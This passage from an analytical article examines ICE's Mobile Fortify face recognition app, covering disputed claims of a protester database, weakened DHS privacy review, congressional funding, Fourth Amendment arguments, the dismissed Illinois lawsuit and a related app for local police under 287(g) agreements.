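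Fagan's video is strong evidence of what the agent said, but it can't show what his phone did. In March, a federal judge in Maine declined to issue an emergency order. The US District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had no evidence that the database existed. Their lawyers conceded that they didn't know whether the agents had run the images through Mobile Fortify, or whether the phones even belonged to the government. The government called the remarks "empty threats" that broke DHS policy, and said a search of ICE and HSI databases had found no entry for either woman. But the judge noticed that the government's lawyers carefully avoided saying that no such database existed.

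Lyons was more precise in an April letter to members of Congress, which NPR obtained. He again denied that ICE had a database of protesters, and said DHS had no "separate, standalone database" of people whom agents had encountered but not arrested. But he acknowledged that ICE collects "biographic and biometric information" in such encounters and treats it as an official record. Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE denies having a protester database*, quoted an ACLU lawyer who pointed out that this would allow agents to put the information in existing databases. On that reading, Lyons' denial could be literally true but misleading.

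Evidence from the Maine case supports that reading. In Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on October 2, lawyers for the observers said that an agent had created a record on another plaintiff, Carlyn Williams, in an investigative database. They said he had also tried to create one on Hilton but failed, and had created records on other observers at the Home Depot, whom he called "professional protestors". WIRED reported that Palantir had built the database, according to Political Wire's *ICE Has Been Dumping Protester Photos Into a Database* (2026). The motion is one side's argument, but it draws on government records and testimony. If it is right, ICE may have told the truth when it said Hilton was not in its databases, but the threats were backed by action.

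Williams' case, which provides the best-documented record of an observer, probably began with a license plate lookup, a much older and simpler technique than face recognition. Williams wasn't at the scene. Her spouse, Xenia Pantos, had stopped to watch agents while driving Williams' car, and hours later a man who said he was from DHS phoned Williams and asked who else drove it. He had apparently traced the plate to her. When the couple returned from Quebec in March, in Pantos' car, a border officer asked Williams about her own vehicle and its plate number.

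A more direct official admission came in June, when Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor as DHS secretary, told Congress that the department had used face recognition on people gathered outside Delaney Hall, a New Jersey immigration detention center where protesters had clashed with officers. According to Joffe-Block, he warned people who assault officers, "verbally assault" them or damage property that "we will find you, we will arrest you".

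## Oversight, official responses and the extension to local police

Mullin's admission came about a year after agents began using Mobile Fortify. Several checks are supposed to happen before agents start scanning faces.

### Privacy review

At DHS, a privacy review starts with a Privacy Threshold Analysis, in which the office that wants a tool describes what data it collects, from whom, and how long the department will keep the data. Privacy officials then decide whether the tool needs a privacy impact assessment, a longer document on the risks and how the agency plans to reduce them. The E-Government Act of 2002 generally requires one before a federal agency uses new technology to collect identifiable information about the public. Agencies normally publish impact assessments but usually keep threshold analyses internal.

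The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline lists the February 2025 threshold analysis for Mobile Fortify but no impact assessment. DHS may have relied on older reviews of the databases the app searches. CBP's Traveler Verification Service went through years of pilot programs, rulemaking and privacy review, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. But CBP planned to use that service at ports of entry, where it limited how long it kept photographs and let citizens opt out if their documents proved their identity. A review of that system is little help in judging the risks of scanning strangers in a parking lot.

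In 2023, DHS also issued Directive 026-11, a department-wide rule that required bias testing of face recognition and oversight by the privacy and civil rights offices. Illinois and Chicago, which sued DHS in January 2026, say the department rescinded it on or before February 14, 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reviewed records showing that DHS approved Mobile Fortify after removing department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantling centralized privacy reviews.

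The app faced a weaker review than it would have a few months earlier, though the sequence doesn't prove that DHS dropped the rules in order to approve it. The old directive would not have solved every problem, since it let citizens opt out only of uses unrelated to law enforcement. Its bias testing would probably have mattered more than the opt-out, because error rates can differ widely between groups.

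A threshold analysis is also weak because it looks at one tool at a time. WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS wants a single system to search faces, fingerprints and iris scans across its agencies, although it was unclear how workable the plan was. If DHS builds it, a review of any one app would miss much of what an agent could learn from a photograph.

### Letters, a bill and $70 billion

On September 11, 2025, nine Democratic senators wrote to Lyons urging ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify. They warned that such technology is often biased and inaccurate, particularly for people of color, and asked for the agency's policies on the app. Senators wrote again in November. An agency can fairly safely ignore such letters from the minority party, because the majority controls the committees that issue subpoenas.

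Questions from Congress have still produced some useful evidence. Lyons described ICE's record-keeping in his April letter to members. At the June hearing, Mullin went beyond his admission about Delaney Hall and said DHS had been able to identify people there who had also attended protests in Oregon, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

Six Democratic lawmakers have proposed a bill that would confine Mobile Fortify to ports of entry, where CBP first used the face search, and make DHS delete photographs of citizens but not of immigrants. It would also end the local police version, as Cox reported. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

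Congress has more power over DHS when the department needs money, and it gave up much of that power in a bill Del Valle covered in *Congress just gave DHS another $70 billion*, published on June 9, 2026. The House passed the bill that day, 214 to 212, four days after the Senate passed it 52 to 47. Republicans used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

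No Democrat voted for the bill, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was the only Republican senator to vote against it. In the House, Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, first voted no. He switched after talking with Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Appropriations Committee Chair Tom Cole, according to a report in The Hill that Del Valle cites. Without his switch, the vote would have tied 213 to 213 and the bill would have failed.

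Democrats had tried to use the bill to block President Trump's $1.8 billion "anti-weaponization fund", meant to compensate people who say the federal government victimized them. They had also asked for reforms of ICE and CBP after agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti. The final bill includes neither. Del Valle doesn't list the reforms or mention face recognition, so her article isn't evidence that Congress rejected limits on Mobile Fortify.

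The money covers three years, which is about what remains of Trump's term. Mary Gay Scanlon, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said on the House floor that DHS had yet to spend $100 billion of the nearly $200 billion it received under the 2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act. If her figure is right, the new bill left the department with about $170 billion to spend without asking Congress again. Lawmakers who want to limit face scanning would normally threaten to withhold next year's funding, but ICE can now operate for a long time without it.

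The annual funding bill still gives Democrats some leverage because it normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. But blocking it may hurt the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) more than ICE. TSA airport screeners went weeks without pay during an earlier DHS shutdown. Del Valle appears to confuse the two bills at one point. She cites Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, as saying that "the bill" cuts money for cybersecurity and the TSA, but the linked press release is about the 2027 Homeland Security funding bill.

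Del Valle notes that only 33 percent of voters in a recent poll approved of how ICE was doing its job. She quotes several critics of the bill, including Todd Schulte of the immigration reform group FWD.us, who called it "a historic mistake". She doesn't quote anyone explaining their vote for the bill, so the article is more useful for understanding how it passed than why it passed.

### The legal arguments

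DHS has said little publicly about why the scans are lawful. In a statement to NPR, it said its methods are constitutional and that ICE uses technology "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests". The statement, as NPR quoted it, doesn't cite a law or court decision. It refers to investigating "criminal activity", although being in the country without permission is generally a civil violation.

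Critics object that nobody can refuse a scan. ICE's privacy document confirms this, so the dispute is about whether the agency needs consent. Police do many things without consent, including fingerprinting people they have arrested, but agents often scan people before arresting them, and sometimes without intending to arrest them. CBP's decision to let citizens opt out at airports suggests that the government once considered this kind of face search intrusive enough to offer a choice.

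The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, applies differently to the stop and the scan. Agents need reasonable suspicion to detain someone briefly, but not to talk to someone who is free to walk away. Photographing someone in public is usually not a search. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court wrote that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be a mystery to the world. Critics could cite *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's locations, even though passersby might have seen each movement. A face search similarly uses a face anyone can see to get information that only a government database can reveal. It is unclear whether courts would extend *Carpenter* to a single scan.

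The critics' argument is stronger when agents detain someone in order to scan them. Illinois and Chicago say agents detained Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago resident who told them he was a US citizen but had no identification on him. By their account, the agents handcuffed him, put him in an unmarked vehicle and scanned his face, then confirmed his citizenship and released him. In Aurora, Illinois, Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers near a high school. When one said he was a citizen but had no ID, an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?"

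Illinois and Chicago also argue that Congress never authorized these scans. Congress told DHS to build a biometric system to track noncitizens entering and leaving the country. They say the law allows agents to collect biometrics inside the country only after the government has started a removal case. Agents using Mobile Fortify scan people first, then use the result to decide whether they have a case.

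Immigration law lets officers question anyone they believe to be a noncitizen about their right to be in the country. DHS could plausibly argue that a scan is a faster way to get the answer, but people can decline to answer a question, and a scan gets the answer anyway. So I don't think the power to question people settles whether officers may scan them.

### Lawsuits and rulings

None of the court rulings described in coverage of these cases decided whether Mobile Fortify is legal. The Illinois case came closest to testing its legality. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on January 12, challenges a "Biometric Scanning Policy" along with roving patrols, warrantless arrests and the use of riot control weapons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, the state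 and city claimed violations of the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, and of the law on how agencies make policy. They also claimed that DHS had acted without authority from Congress.

On November 30, 2026, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because she found that the state lacked standing, the right to bring it. Many agents had left Illinois by January, and any future harm was speculative. A feared return of agents in 2026 had not happened on the same scale. Ellis also noted that an appeals court had already thrown out her earlier order limiting agents' use of force in Chicago. The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) attributes the dismissal to late filing, but the state had not missed a deadline.

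Ellis wrote that she "does not condone" the administration's conduct and gave Illinois and Chicago until February 1 to refile. Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026) presents this as giving the state what it needs to sue again, which is somewhat generous. Ellis told the plaintiffs to focus on policies in which they have a direct interest and for which they can point to "active enforcement at the time they file". ICE still uses the app, so face scanning might fit that description better than a military-style operation that has ended. But the state would need evidence of current scans in Illinois, and scans on agents' phones leave few traces that outsiders can see.

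Other cases concern the app only indirectly. The Maine observers, who asked for a preliminary injunction in October, are suing mainly over retaliation for watching agents. Del Valle noted in her May article on profiling that a federal judge in Minnesota had ruled that agents made warrantless arrests largely on the basis of race. She doesn't say whether that ruling covered face scans. Limits on stops would reduce scans even if no judge ruled on the app.

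### Local police

Some 287(g) agreements between ICE and local police, named after a section of the Immigration and Nationality Act, apply only in jails. Under the Task Force Model, officers can arrest immigrants for ICE during their ordinary duties, so a traffic stop can become an immigration check. The officer then has to establish who the person is, as an ICE agent does after stopping a stranger.

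In November 2025, CBP publicly released Mobile Identify, a facial recognition app for local police, according to 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants*. After a scan, the app displayed an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. Cox reports that the app disappeared from Google's app store soon after its release and had not returned by June 2026, but gives no reason for the removal.

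That June, Cox published the threshold analysis for an app called the ICE Task Force Module, which compares a face with DHS and State Department records. The officer then sees either an instruction to "not detain or arrest under ICE jurisdiction" or a reference code to use when asking ICE for more information. Cox thinks the app is Mobile Identify under another name. Biometric Update thought it was probably Mobile Fortify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Cox's explanation fits better, because Mobile Fortify shows agents a person's name and immigration history, while Mobile Identify and the Task Force Module give officers little more than an instruction.

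Showing the officer less information protects people's privacy, but it could also make mistakes harder to catch. In the Oregon case, the two different names were at least a warning sign. A local officer with only a reference code would have to wait for ICE to notice such a mistake.

DHS acknowledges in the threshold analysis that officers won't know whether someone is a citizen before scanning them. It keeps these photographs for 15 years as well. Nate Wessler of the ACLU called the analysis "embarrassingly cursory" and told Cox that local police would be making immigration decisions they had no training for. Clare Garvie, a lawyer at New York University's Policing Project, told NPR it was unclear whether officers needed any suspicion before using the app, or could walk around photographing anyone they liked. Biometric Update raised questions about whether anyone could audit the data or challenge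 a wrong match.

Patrick Eddington of the libertarian Cato Institute worries most about scale. ICE official Matthew Elliston said at a border security conference that federal agents had already used Mobile Fortify more than 200,000 times, according to several attendees who spoke to 404 Media. That is about double the figure from January. ICE also plans to develop smartglasses to supplement the app. Local police could add many more scans, because they stop people every day for reasons unrelated to immigration.

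Roughly 1,200 to 1,300 agencies were potential users of the local app, but the number actually using it is harder to establish, and DHS has not announced that it will give the app to all of them. In early June, Cox counted 1,220 agencies in the whole 287(g) program, across 32 states and two territories. Two weeks later, NPR put the number in the Task Force Model alone at around 1,300. Because that model is only part of the program, either more agencies had joined in the meantime or the two outlets counted differently.

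Nobody outside the government has established how many local police have access. NPR reported in a headline that some do, based on the launch date in the threshold analysis, September 24, 2025. On air, its reporter was more careful, saying "We don't know for sure" (Anderson, 2026, *DHS document shares plan to give local police departments facial recognition tech*). Cox wrote that it was unclear when, or even if, DHS would roll the app out. At least a few officers have probably had access since Mobile Identify was released, but being able to download an app doesn't prove that anyone used it to scan a face.

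287(g) agreements are voluntary, and a state can forbid its police to sign them. The administration has responded to such limits with threats. In her June article on DHS funding, Del Valle reported that Tom Homan, Trump's border czar, had promised to send New York City "more ICE agents than you've ever seen" if the state passed a bill limiting cooperation with DHS.
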